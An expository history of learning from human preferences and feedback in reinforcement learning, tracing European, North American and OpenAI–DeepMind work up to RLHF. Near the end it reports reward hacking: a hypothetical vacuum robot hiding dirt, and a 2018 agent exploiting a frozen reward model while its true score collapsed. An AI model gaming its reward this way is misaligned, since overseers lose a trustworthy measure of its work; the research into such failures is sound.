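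In the Darmstadt paper *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Peters and colleagues had the expert rate trajectories with numbers instead of comparing them. Such ratings also give comparisons, since a trajectory rated 8 beats one rated 5, but the ratings can't be recovered from the comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF broadly enough to include learning from ratings. Hüllermeier and Cheng, with Busa-Fekete, instead treated whole policies as the arms of a bandit.

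### The whole loop in 2016

The closest match to RLHF came from Darmstadt. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) removed the need for a simulator or previously collected data. Its algorithm repeats four steps: estimate how the expert scores trajectories, improve the policy, run the new policy to get new trajectories, and ask the expert for another preference.

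For the first step they tried several ways of fitting the score. The most elaborate combined two terms for each preference. One depends only on whether the score puts the two trajectories in the right order. The other is a sigmoid function of the gap between their scores, which is the Bradley–Terry curve with adjustable steepness. With 25 preferences, the first term has a weight of 24/25 and the sigmoid 1/25, so getting one more preference right always counts for more than widening the gaps in the others. A mistaken answer makes the right scoring function less likely but does not rule it out. The Bradley–Terry curve was therefore already in use, in a minor role, a year before the 2017 paper.

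The second step used a new actor-critic RL algorithm, in which one component estimates how good each action is and another adjusts the policy accordingly. After every round, the new policy may differ from the old one by at most a fixed Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The limit stops the policy from settling too early on a score that may be wrong, and it keeps the trajectories varied enough for comparisons between them to be informative. TRPO, the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for their simulated robots, works in a comparable way. InstructGPT's KL penalty differs in that it ties the model to its starting point throughout training, while here the reference point moves with the policy.

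In each round the policy produced ten trajectories. The algorithm took the one with the highest estimated score and asked whether it was better than the best so far. After an initial round with two questions, it asked one question per round. Wirth and colleagues tested this on four tasks:

- On the grid world from 2014, a simple version of the method did better than Akrour's algorithm over about 25 preferences.
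- The bicycle task ran for 25 rounds.
- On the task of swinging up a pendulum, which ran for 40 rounds, every version struggled to get past the same plateau, though all of them converged in the end.
- On the acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum that has to swing itself up, the median policy reached a value of −211 after 15 rounds, against −385 for an earlier Darmstadt method. (Closer to zero is better.) A random policy rarely finishes this task, so the researchers had to make sure that each run produced a usable comparison in its first three rounds.

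The simple version used linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, and solved each fitting problem in under a tenth of a second. The elaborate version took 80 to 150 seconds and was no better overall. Wirth and colleagues also concluded that carefully chosen questions might be unnecessary, since random variation in the policy was enough as long as the limit on each update controlled it. This is evidence against the French group's emphasis on the choice of question, but it is weak because it comes from only four small tasks.

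A program compared the trajectories by their true total reward, or by the number of steps they took on the acrobot. No person took part. The researchers write that they wanted to analyse noisy preferences in future work.

The survey by Wirth and colleagues sets out the general procedure behind all the methods that learn a score. Start with some policy and no preferences, and then repeat:

1. Run the policy from a sample of starting states and keep the trajectories.
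2. Choose two trajectories to compare and ask the expert which is better.
3. Add the answer to the collection and fit the score, or utility function, to all the answers so far.
4. Compute a new policy that earns as high a score as possible.

The OpenAI–DeepMind method of Christiano and colleagues also follows this procedure. The survey was submitted in December 2016, before that method was public, and revised in November 2017. The final version lists the method in a table with other algorithms that learn a utility function. It differs from them in using a deep network for the score.

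### What kept the tasks small

| Work | What the algorithm learns | How the policy improves | Allowance for wrong answers | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012 | An order of actions in each state | It takes the top-ranked action | Significance test on repeated roll-outs | Pole, car in valley, simulated cancer |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Linear score | Evolution strategy | Rankings may be broken at a cost | Maze robot, pair of robots |
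| Akrour's group, 2014 | Probabilities over linear scores | Evolution strategy, or RL on stored data | Threshold model | Grid world, bicycle |
| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Linear score | Actor-critic RL on fresh data | Small weight on a sigmoid | Grid world, bicycle, pendulum, acrobot |

On this evidence, Kaufmann and colleagues are right that the structure of RLHF existed before the labs used it. But the 2011 papers they name support this less well than later work does. The method in the German paper learns no score, and the French one does not train a policy on its score by RL in the usual sense. If either were the only precedent, the labs could claim to have been the first to combine the parts. The 2016 paper makes that claim hard to defend for the loop itself.

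The European algorithms probably could not have learned to play Atari games, however much computing they were given. Nearly all of them used linear scores, which work only if the features already contain what the expert cares about. In the chess work, people chose the features. Akrour's group derived them from the robot's readings, and the 2016 algorithm placed several hundred bell-shaped functions around states that the policy had visited. These last two approaches saved the designer work, but both become unmanageable as the number of inputs grows. Wirth and colleagues say the same of the more flexible scores based on kernels, which let a linear method behave like a non-linear one. They credit the deep network of Christiano and colleagues with overcoming the problem. Scaling up therefore took at least one change of method, although replacing a linear function with a deep network was already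 familiar in RL by 2017.

The European methods were also limited by the kind of question they used. Most had the expert compare whole trajectories, which could be 500 steps long on the acrobot, so a single answer had to account for everything that happened in them. The trajectories also had to begin in the same state, because otherwise the algorithm couldn't distinguish a preference for the behaviour from a preference for the easier starting position. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle different starting states, and listed this as an open problem.

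The simulated judges make the results harder to interpret. According to the survey, nearly all the methods outside robotics and board games had been tested on textbook problems, with preferences derived from the true reward. Such a test shows whether an algorithm can recover a known reward, but it gives little evidence of how the algorithm would handle an expert who is bored, inconsistent or looking for something no formula captures. The tests also differed in noise, features and stopping rules, and Wirth and colleagues write that a satisfactory comparison of the algorithms was not yet possible.

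Several of these limits came from an assumption that the expert's time was the scarce resource. Both groups therefore designed for a few dozen answers, which suits a linear score with a few hundred weights at most, but a deep network needs far more data. As late as the end of 2017, the survey concluded that human labour is expensive and that the field most needed ways to ask fewer questions. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, saw little point in reducing the number of answers any further. The Europeans may have been right for a laboratory with one expert and a real robot. But as long as they designed for a few dozen answers, they had little reason to try a method that used thousands.

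## Learning from human trainers in North American universities before 2017

The European groups saved the expert's time by asking few questions. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, at Oregon State University, also made each question shorter. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), funded by the US Office of Naval Research, the expert compared two snippets of behaviour, in most tasks only ten steps long. Other North American groups had a person signal "good" or "bad" while the agent was acting, instead of making comparisons.

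### Guessing the policy in the expert's head

Wilson and colleagues assumed that the expert has an ideal policy in mind, and that the better of two clips is the one closer to what this policy would have done. The algorithm tries to work out which policy it is:

1. Pick a starting state and two policies that fit the expert's answers so far. Run both from that state in a simulator to get two clips.
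2. Ask the expert which clip is more like the behaviour they want.
3. For every candidate policy, calculate how probable the answer would be if that candidate were the expert's ideal.
4. Raise the probability of the candidates that made the answer likely, lower the others, and return to step 1.

Step 3 needs a likelihood, a formula for the probability of an answer. The algorithm imagines the candidate policy starting where the clips started, and measures how far each clip strays from what the candidate would do. At each step it adds the difference between the two states to the difference between the two actions, and it sums these over the clip. If dA and dB are the expected distances of clips A and B, then

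P(A preferred to B) = Φ((dB − dA) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how often the expert errs on close pairs. The experiments used σ = 1. If clip A is at a distance of 2 from the candidate's behaviour and clip B at 3, the expert should choose A with a probability of 0.84. The Bradley–Terry formula gives 0.73 for the same gap, but the two curves have much the same shape.

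Suppose only two candidate policies are left, equally probable. One gives the expert a 0.84 probability of picking A, and the other gives 0.16. If the expert picks A, the first candidate's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.84. A second answer of the same kind would raise it to about 0.97. These updated probabilities are called the posterior. Real policies have too many parameters to calculate it exactly, so Wilson and colleagues used Hybrid Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows the slope of the posterior towards more probable policies. The agent then adopts the most probable policy in the sample. Unlike an agent in RLHF, it never practises against a learned reward.

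They tried two ways of choosing the next question. Query by disagreement picks a starting state, draws two policies from the posterior, and asks the expert only if the two would behave differently enough from that state. Otherwise it tries another state, which also spares the expert from judging clips that look alike. Expected belief change generates a batch of possible questions and estimates how far each answer would shift the posterior, weighting the answers by their probability. In the example with two candidates, either answer moves each candidate's probability by 0.34. A question on which both candidates make the same prediction would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the algorithm would not ask it. Expected belief change takes about ten times as much computation as query by disagreement. Unlike the criterion of Akrour's group, it counts only information about the expert's ideal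 and ignores how good the clips are.

The tests used four standard tasks. The policy had 12 or 16 parameters on three of them and 100 on the fourth, which was to keep a bicycle upright for 30,000 steps. The clips for the bicycle task were 300 steps long, only a few seconds of riding.

- On the car in the valley, 50 questions chosen by expected belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones. Random questions tended to show pairs that were hard to tell apart, and later ones resembled earlier ones.
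- Choosing the questions also helped a great deal in balancing a pole on a cart.
- On the acrobot, random questions found the target policy after only 25 answers, so there was little left to improve.
- On the bicycle, random questions again did almost as well. The researchers started every clip near balance, because from most other positions no policy can save the bicycle, and from there bad riding is easy to spot.

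A program, not a person, answered these questions. The researchers designed a near-optimal target policy for each task by hand, and the program compared the clips with it, using the same distance measure and random errors that the algorithm assumed. The algorithm therefore had a correct model of its judge, which it would never have of a person. The results show that the inference works and that the choice of questions sometimes matters, but they are little evidence of whether people judge clips by their distance from an ideal. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any state and a supply of sensible starting states. Even so, the short clips were practical, and Christiano's team later closely followed this format when asking people for comparisons.

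### Training an agent like a dog

The groups that let people reward an agent directly took their ideas from animal training. Before 2010 they usually fed the person's signal to an ordinary RL algorithm as reward. Isbell and colleagues did so with Cobot, a program that learned from many users' reactions in an online chat room.

At the MIT Media Lab, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people teaching a simulated robot used reward both to judge its past actions, as RL assumes, and to guide what it did next. They then changed the robot so that people could give it guidance, and a second study found significant improvements on several measures of learning. In a related user study, *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal observed that people change how they teach as they form an idea of how the learner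 works. An algorithm that treats human reward only as a consistent judgement of past actions will therefore misinterpret some of it.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, drew a different conclusion at the University of Texas at Austin. An RL agent has to trace a reward back through a long history, but a trainer who watches an action has already considered where it will lead. The button press is then a label on that action, and learning to predict it is ordinary supervised learning. Their framework, TAMER, repeats a short loop:

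1. If the trainer has pressed a button, compare the signal with the one the model predicted for the recent action, and adjust the model to reduce the error.
2. If there was no signal, change nothing, since the trainer may have looked away or stopped.
3. Predict the trainer's signal for every available action, and take the action with the highest prediction.

A TAMER agent picks the action with the highest predicted signal from the trainer, without adding up future rewards. It does not need to try actions at random, because a trainer who keeps punishing a bad action eventually lowers its predicted signal below that of some other action. In fast tasks the algorithm has to allow for the trainer's reaction time. In the car task, where the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, TAMER spread each signal evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before it.

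Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. Knox and Stone's instructions allowed about ten minutes for practice and fifteen for the experiment. By their third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. An earlier learning program cleared 5 lines at that stage and reached its peak of 50 after about 120 games. A genetic algorithm learned nothing in its first 500 games but cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Human training thus improved play much faster at the start but reached a far lower peak than the genetic algorithm. Most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

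Nineteen people also trained agents on the car in the valley. On average, their agents beat a conventional RL program during the first five attempts, after which the program caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the fifteen who had one. Unlike the Oregon State experiments, these tests used real people, many of them unfamiliar with the technology.

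TAMER learns something close to a reward model, which predicts human judgments and replaces them when no trainer is present. But it rates one action at a time, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. In RLHF, an RL algorithm maximises the reward model's score over a whole trajectory.

### A prosthetic arm

*Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), by Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues at the University of Alberta, went back to using the human trainer's signal as reward. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, was a co-author. A myoelectric prosthesis reads electrical signals from the wearer's muscles, and an amputee can't usually adjust its controller without clinical help. The group wanted wearers to train the arm by approving or disapproving of what it did.

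The researchers recorded muscle signals from one able-bodied volunteer who repeatedly reached out, relaxed and pulled back an arm. The system had to turn these signals into elbow and wrist movements of a simulated robot arm. The user watched the arm on a screen, with the target position drawn over it, and pressed keys to give rewards of +0.5 or −0.5. The reward was otherwise zero, apart from a quickly fading trace of the last key press. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 5 milliseconds each, or 25 minutes of simulated movement, and required less than 10 minutes of interaction from the user. The arm then followed the targets most of the time, including on signals recorded on a different day. The study was more a demonstration of the idea than a clinical result, because it used a simulated arm and a single able-bodied volunteer.

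### Praise that depends on the learner

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, and chose a learning method that could adapt to the change. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this suspicion directly in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, which appeared in January 2017, a few months before the OpenAI–DeepMind paper. Most of the team worked at Brown, North Carolina State and Washington State universities.

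They recruited people online to train a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square by a short route without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was not the shortest. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). For the first step of that round, the average rating was:

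- 9.8 if the dog had been bad,
- −18.3 if it had been alright,
- −10.8 if it had been good.

People who had seen worse behavior mildly praised the same step that the others disapproved of. The difference between the "bad" group and each of the other groups was statistically significant. People were, if anything, harsher on the alright dog than on the good one, so the experiment does not show that feedback gets steadily harsher as expectations rise. Telling participants in advance how well the dog was trained may have strengthened the effect.

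MacGlashan and colleagues interpreted such ratings as estimates of the advantage, a standard quantity in RL. The advantage of an action is the total reward expected after taking it, minus the total expected under the agent's current policy. Suppose three actions lead to totals of 2, 6 and 10. An agent that nearly always takes the worst one averages about 2, so the middle action has an advantage of about +4 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, it averages about 10, and the middle action's advantage falls to about −4. The best action's advantage shrinks towards zero as the agent adopts it, which would explain why trainers give less feedback over time.

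Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), is an actor-critic method in which the trainer replaces the critic. It uses the trainer's feedback directly in the update, so praise makes the recent action more likely and criticism less likely. To allow for reaction time, the robot version applied each signal to what had happened about 0.2 seconds before.

The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. A trainer using a games controller taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned three of them but failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. In one, the robot had to alternate between a ball and a cylinder, and TAMER forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. In the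 other, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole approach, but TAMER can't apply a reward to a long history of actions. The forgetting is easy to reproduce. If many quick rewards have taught TAMER to expect 5 for staying still and 2 for moving forward, a single reward of 1 for staying still may lower the first prediction below 2, so that the robot drives off. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the behaviour. The comparison is informal, however, because the trainer was one of the researchers and the team had designed the image features by hand to pick out the ball and a coloured cylinder.

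MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH's basic update reaches a local optimum if the trainer's signals equal the advantage on average. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

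Asking for comparisons avoids part of this difficulty, because a person can judge two clips against each other without deciding what counts as good for this learner at this stage.

### What a permanent trainer would cost

These methods need a person for as long as the agent is learning. COACH changes the policy only when it receives feedback. TAMER can act alone but cannot improve through practice, because its model improves only when the trainer presses a button. Pilarski's arm keeps learning without feedback, so if approval stops, the algorithm starts to experiment again and may spoil a good policy. Pilarski and colleagues could freeze learning after training, but they would have preferred a way to keep the reward consistent while the person was less active.

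That was no burden when training took minutes. Christiano and colleagues objected that deep RL needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. At the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a person watching in real time would cost:

| Experience | Wages | Time at 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 70 hours (the Hopper's backflip) | about $510 | under 2 weeks |
| 1,000 hours | $7,250 | 25 weeks |
| 5,000 hours | $36,250 | about 2 years and 5 months |

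The computing for one Atari run cost about $25, so even 1,000 hours of a trainer's time would cost 290 times as much. The delay might be worse than the expense, because a simulator can run faster than real time, but a person can't usefully watch it at that speed. Researchers also repeat their runs to check the results, and the trainer would have to start again each time.

The calculation assumes that an agent with a live trainer would need as much experience as one without. The Tetris agents needed less, because their trainers guided them and they started with a simple model and ready-made features. A deep network that learns from raw images starts with neither a simple model nor ready-made features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep networks by adding a phase of unsupervised pretraining before the human feedback. So direct feedback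 could work with deep networks if much of the learning happened by other means.

### Inferring what a person wants from what they do

Other researchers inferred the goal from a person's behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, an algorithm takes a record of someone performing a task and searches for a reward function that would explain their choices. Researchers can then train an agent on that reward. Like other methods based on demonstrations, the approach is of little use when the person can't do the task.

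Classical inverse RL also treats the person as acting alone and acting optimally. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped that assumption in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They describe a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not know at first what that reward is. As *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains, the human then has a reason to behave informatively, because a robot that understands the goal will be more helpful. A cook might begin with an ingredient that only the intended dish contains, even if another order would be quicker for someone working alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that behaving as one would alone is not the best strategy in this game.

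The cooperative game leaves out the difficulty of stating a reward function. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that the human in the game observes the reward function exactly, so an efficient solution might be for the human to send the robot the function's parameters, after which both could run ordinary RL. Someone who could do that would not need feedback methods. Christiano and colleagues called their own method an instance of the game in which the human can only state preferences. That description fits their aim better than their algorithm, because their reward predictor treats each answer as a noisy report about two clips and does not account for a person trying to teach.

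## What the 2017 OpenAI–DeepMind paper took over and what it added

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems related to accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Two of its six authors were at universities, Christiano at Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, and the other four worked at Google Brain and OpenAI. One of the problems was reward hacking. Another was scalable supervision, which arises when the real objective takes too much time or effort to check often. For example, a householder can tell whether a robot has cleaned a room well, but can't inspect every movement of its arm.

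In January 2017, five months before the paper on preferences, Christiano (2017) presented a larger plan. An expert first trains a weak RL agent by demonstration, feedback or inverse RL. The expert and the agent then work together and think for longer to find better decisions, and the procedure repeats. He called producing the reward function the key challenge. One of the unsolved problems he listed was semi-supervised learning, or learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In 2016 he had written about the RL version, in which an agent sees its reward for only a small part of its experience.

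University researchers were also worrying about reward hacking. Wirth and colleagues, citing Amodei and colleagues, list it first among the difficulties of designing a reward. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward when its camera sees no dirt, and so may learn to cover the dirt up.

### Three processes at once

By June 2017 Christiano was at OpenAI. The method he published with colleagues there and at DeepMind has two neural networks, a policy and a reward predictor, and runs three processes at the same time:

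1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and an RL algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the predictor gives.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. Supervised learning fits the predictor to the person's answers so far.

The processes in the 2017 method run without waiting for one another, whereas the Darmstadt algorithm of 2016 ran its steps in turn. The agent's reward therefore keeps changing while it learns. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly and had already worked with changing rewards. They used TRPO for the simulated robots and A2C for the Atari games, with settings that already worked for ordinary RL. The only setting they adjusted was TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions unpredictable. Without it, an agent can stop exploring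 too early while its reward is still changing.

For each pair, the person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program throws away the pairs marked "can't tell", although the German framework of 2012 had deliberately made room for pairs that nobody can rank. The other answers go into a cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

loss = −(μ1 ln P1 + μ2 ln P2)

P1 and P2 are the predicted probabilities that the person prefers clip 1 or clip 2. μ1 and μ2 are the person's votes, with 1 for the preferred clip and 0 for the other, or a half each for a tie. This is the Bradley–Terry log loss, extended to allow ties. If the predictor gives the clips probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the loss for a tie is 0.81. That loss reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the two scores are equal, so training on a tie moves the scores closer together.

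The assumption that one answer in ten is random also limits the loss from a careless answer. If the predictor puts one clip 10 points ahead and the person picks the other, the loss is about 3 instead of 10.

The team trained three predictors, each on its own random sample of the answers, and averaged their rescaled outputs. To choose which pairs to show the person, the program drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and had each predictor forecast the person's choice. It kept the pairs on which the forecasts varied most, because an answer is most useful when it can show that one of the predictors is wrong. If the predictors give clip A chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being chosen, the variance is 0.107, which is high, so the person will probably see the pair. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair, even though the person's choice is as uncertain as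 it could be.

A quarter of the comparisons for the robots, and 500 of those for each Atari game, came from an untrained policy. After that, the program requested comparisons less and less often, and on the robots the rate had halved after 2 million steps. This schedule gave the predictor a reasonable start and left some comparisons for the new situations that a better policy reaches.

In the standard robot and Atari tasks, the agent can get hints about the goal, because an episode ends when the robot falls over and the Atari screen shows the score. The team replaced the early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about, and covered the score with a black patch.

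### What the human judges did

Contractors gave most of the feedback. They compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task, taking three to five seconds on an average pair. For the Atari tasks, they were asked to play the game for five minutes first, then to pick the clip "in which better things happen", judging only by what they saw in the clips.

The instructions also contained rules for each task. For the Hopper, people were to judge movement to the right first and use the height of the robot's centre to break ties. In BeamRider, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. These rules nearly state the reward function in words. The experiments on standard tasks therefore tested whether people could pass on a goal that the researchers already knew, and gave little evidence of how well the method handles a goal that people recognise but have never spelled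 out.

### Results on robots and games

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the agent to nearly match ordinary RL with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also had a program make the comparisons using the true reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as effective as the program's to equally effective. With 1,400 of the program's comparisons, the agent did slightly better than ordinary RL. The team guessed that this was because the learned reward also gives credit for behaviour that usually comes just before success, which makes it easier to learn from.

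Human feedback clearly beat the program's feedback on one task, in which a four-legged robot called the Ant has to move to the right. The instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The ordinary reward contained a similar bonus, but the contractors' preference for upright clips proved more useful.

The seven Atari games were harder, and each took 5,500 human comparisons. Since a comparison shows two clips of 25 steps, these cover 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or about 0.55 percent. The results varied a good deal from game to game:

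- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 answers from the program were enough to match ordinary RL or come close.
- On Seaquest and Qbert, the program's answers took the agent close to the level of ordinary RL, but more slowly. With human answers the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.
- On Space Invaders and Breakout, the agent improved a lot but never caught up with ordinary RL.
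- On the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat the comparable RL algorithm. An agent that explores at random rarely manages to overtake another car, so the game's score teaches it little. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

On most games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as 5,500 answers from the program or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 from the program. The team suggested that the reasons for the shortfall included labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors who labelled the same run, and the uneven pace at which they worked.

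The method was meant for tasks without a reward function. The team trained the Hopper robot to do a backflip with 900 comparisons and the Half-Cheetah robot to run on one leg with 800, each in under an hour. In Enduro, the agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior. The researchers made all these comparisons themselves, and the evidence for the trained behaviors is video.

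Each human-feedback curve shows a single training run, while the curves for feedback from a program and for ordinary RL average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Deep RL results vary considerably between runs, so the size of human feedback's advantage on Ant or Enduro is uncertain. The labelling also varied. One of the researchers judged the clips for two robot tasks because time was short, and progress on Hopper was irregular because a contractor departed from the labelling schedule. The evidence that human comparisons work at all is much stronger, because learning succeeded on most of the fifteen tasks.

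### What happened without each part

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the effect of each removal. In these tests the program answered all the questions.

Of the changes tested, collecting every comparison at the start of training hurt performance most. The early clips come from a clumsy policy, so a predictor trained on them learns only part of the goal. As the agent improves, it reaches situations those clips don't cover. On Pong, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The team concluded that people have to keep giving feedback during training.

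The team also tried single frames in place of clips, on the robots only, and found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. The predictor learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, but above a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The team chose clips of one to two seconds because they were the shortest for which this was true.

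Choosing questions by disagreement helped less, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. The team called it a crude approximation and thought an ideal method would estimate how useful each answer would be, as Akrour's group had tried to do in 2012, but left that for later. Earlier experiments at Darmstadt and Oregon State had also given mixed results, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

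### The price of an answer

The estimate of $25 for computing and $36 for labour assumed one Atari run of about a day on a machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, rented for about $700 a month. The labour came to about 0.7 cents for each of 5,000 answers, not counting the time it took to recruit and instruct contractors. The preprint includes the estimate and the argument that there was little more to gain from asking fewer questions, but the version in the 2017 conference proceedings omits both.

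Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips instead of whole trajectories, as Akrour's group had done. Comparing whole trajectories takes about ten times as much human time per comparison, so Christiano and colleagues could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group while using less than ten times as much human time. Their predictor was a deep network and needed the extra data.

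### Where the parts came from

The researchers say openly where most of the parts came from:

| Component | Precursor they name | What changed in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a reward to comparisons and train a policy on it | Akrour's group, 2012 and 2014 ("the same basic approach") | Much more complex tasks, deep RL, all processes running at once |
| Comparisons of short clips | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Real people as judges, and clips that start in different states |
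| Formula for the probability of a choice | Bradley and Terry, 1952 | Scores summed over the steps of a clip, with one answer in ten assumed random |
| Form of the reward function | Linear functions in the work of Akrour's group | The average of three neural networks |
| Choice of question | Daniel and colleagues, 2014 | Variance among the three networks' forecasts |
| RL algorithm | TRPO (2015) and A2C (2016) | Standard settings, apart from the entropy bonus |

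They also discuss work with live human trainers, including TAMER and the prosthetic arm, but consider those algorithms less similar to their own.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* needs some correction where it says that Akrour's group could assume a reward linear in hand-coded features. According to Wirth and colleagues, the group's 2012 method, like its 2011 one, found its features by clustering.

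Christiano and colleagues also present the work of 2012 and 2014 as the closest precedent, although the 2016 algorithm from Darmstadt is closer. A table in the survey by Wirth and colleagues lists what each algorithm requires, such as a known model of the environment, a policy with a particular parametric form, or a large store of recorded steps. Only the Darmstadt algorithm and the one by Christiano and colleagues have no such requirement. Both also collect new preferences while the policy is still improving. Christiano and colleagues list the Darmstadt paper among earlier work but do not compare it with their own.

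### Clips that start in different states

Unlike Wilson's group, Christiano and colleagues took clips from wherever the agent happened to be, so two clips almost never started from the same state. They acknowledge that this makes the answers harder to interpret, but say their algorithm overcomes the difficulty.

Wirth and colleagues cite this work but say they know of no algorithm that can handle different starting states. That statement may be left over from the first version of their survey. The two groups also have different views of what a comparison measures.

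A contractor might compare two clips of the Ant. In clip A it starts upright and stands still. In clip B it starts on its back and struggles halfway to its feet. The instructions put standing upright first, so the contractor picks A. If the algorithm treats this choice as a preference between two policies, it favours the wrong one, because the behaviour in B was more impressive. The survey suggests correcting for the start by comparing each clip's score with the score expected from its starting state. If a typical clip scores 9 from standing and 1 from lying down, and A scores 10 and B scores 4, then A is 1 point better than expected and B is 3 points better, so B should be preferred.

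The 2017 method does not need this correction, because it does not infer which policy was better. It treats the contractor's choice as a judgment of the moments in the clips, and learns that being upright earns reward. The RL algorithm then has to learn that an Ant on its back should get up. This works as long as the person judges only what happens in the clip, and the Atari instructions told contractors to do so. They were not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation, or whether it had more lives or had reached a higher level. If the agent was already dead when a clip began, they were to treat that as average play.

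So the method avoids the problem partly through its reward function and partly through its instructions to people. The evidence that this works is indirect, because the agents learned but the team did not compare pairs with the same starting state against pairs with different ones. The predictor could still learn the wrong rewards if a judge ignores the instructions, or if a good moment in the task can be recognised only from what came before it.

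### A new idea or good engineering?

Christiano and colleagues claim to have scaled the loop up, but not to have invented it. They place their work in a then-recent trend of using deep networks to scale other kinds of reward learning, including inverse RL and imitation learning.

The paper's ablation tests give some support to the view that universities supplied the main ideas. Asking for feedback throughout training mattered a great deal, and the French and Darmstadt algorithms already did that. Using clips instead of single frames also mattered, and that idea came from Oregon State. Choosing queries by disagreement among predictors, a method the team adapted from Daniel and colleagues, sometimes hurt performance.

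The team did not test how much the deep reward network contributed, though it was the change that mattered most for the harder tasks. They may not have needed it for the robots. Christiano and colleagues point out that the true rewards there are quadratic functions of the inputs, so a simpler way of learning them would have been enough if those had been the only tasks. On Atari the input is a stack of four images, which none of the European scoring methods could have handled. The team's reward predictor for these games had four convolutional layers, the kind of network that RL researchers already used to play Atari. Using such a network to model human judgment was a small design change, but it let the method handle a much larger class of problems.

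Money explains less than people might expect about why labs did this work. A university group could have afforded an Atari run, which cost about $60 including the human labour. The labs had a clear advantage in the full study, which needed many runs, paid contractors, software for collecting their answers, and people who could get deep RL to work reliably. But some of the most useful tools came from universities: TRPO from Berkeley, the robot simulator MuJoCo from the University of Washington, and the Atari test environment from the University of Alberta.

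The 2017 paper looks like a strong piece of engineering that also dropped the European assumption that human answers had to be scarce. Wirth and colleagues welcomed the gain in scalability but noted that the deep network needed many preferences, and they still called the Atari and robot tasks "more complex toy domains".

### Reward models in 2018

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations of play and tested how far people could trust the learned reward. The PbRL survey had suggested a similar combination a year earlier, in which inverse RL learns a first score from demonstrations and preferences then refine it.

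Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The reward predicted by the model kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed. The model had been good enough to train the original agent alongside it, but the new agent found its errors, and there was no human feedback to correct them. This is a stronger version of the 2017 finding about Pong, because this model had already completed a full course of training.

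They also compared the learned reward with the true score on nine games. The two agreed well on BeamRider, Hero and Qbert, and poorly on Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. The good match on Qbert is encouraging after the 2017 failure there, though the two experiments differed in more than one way.

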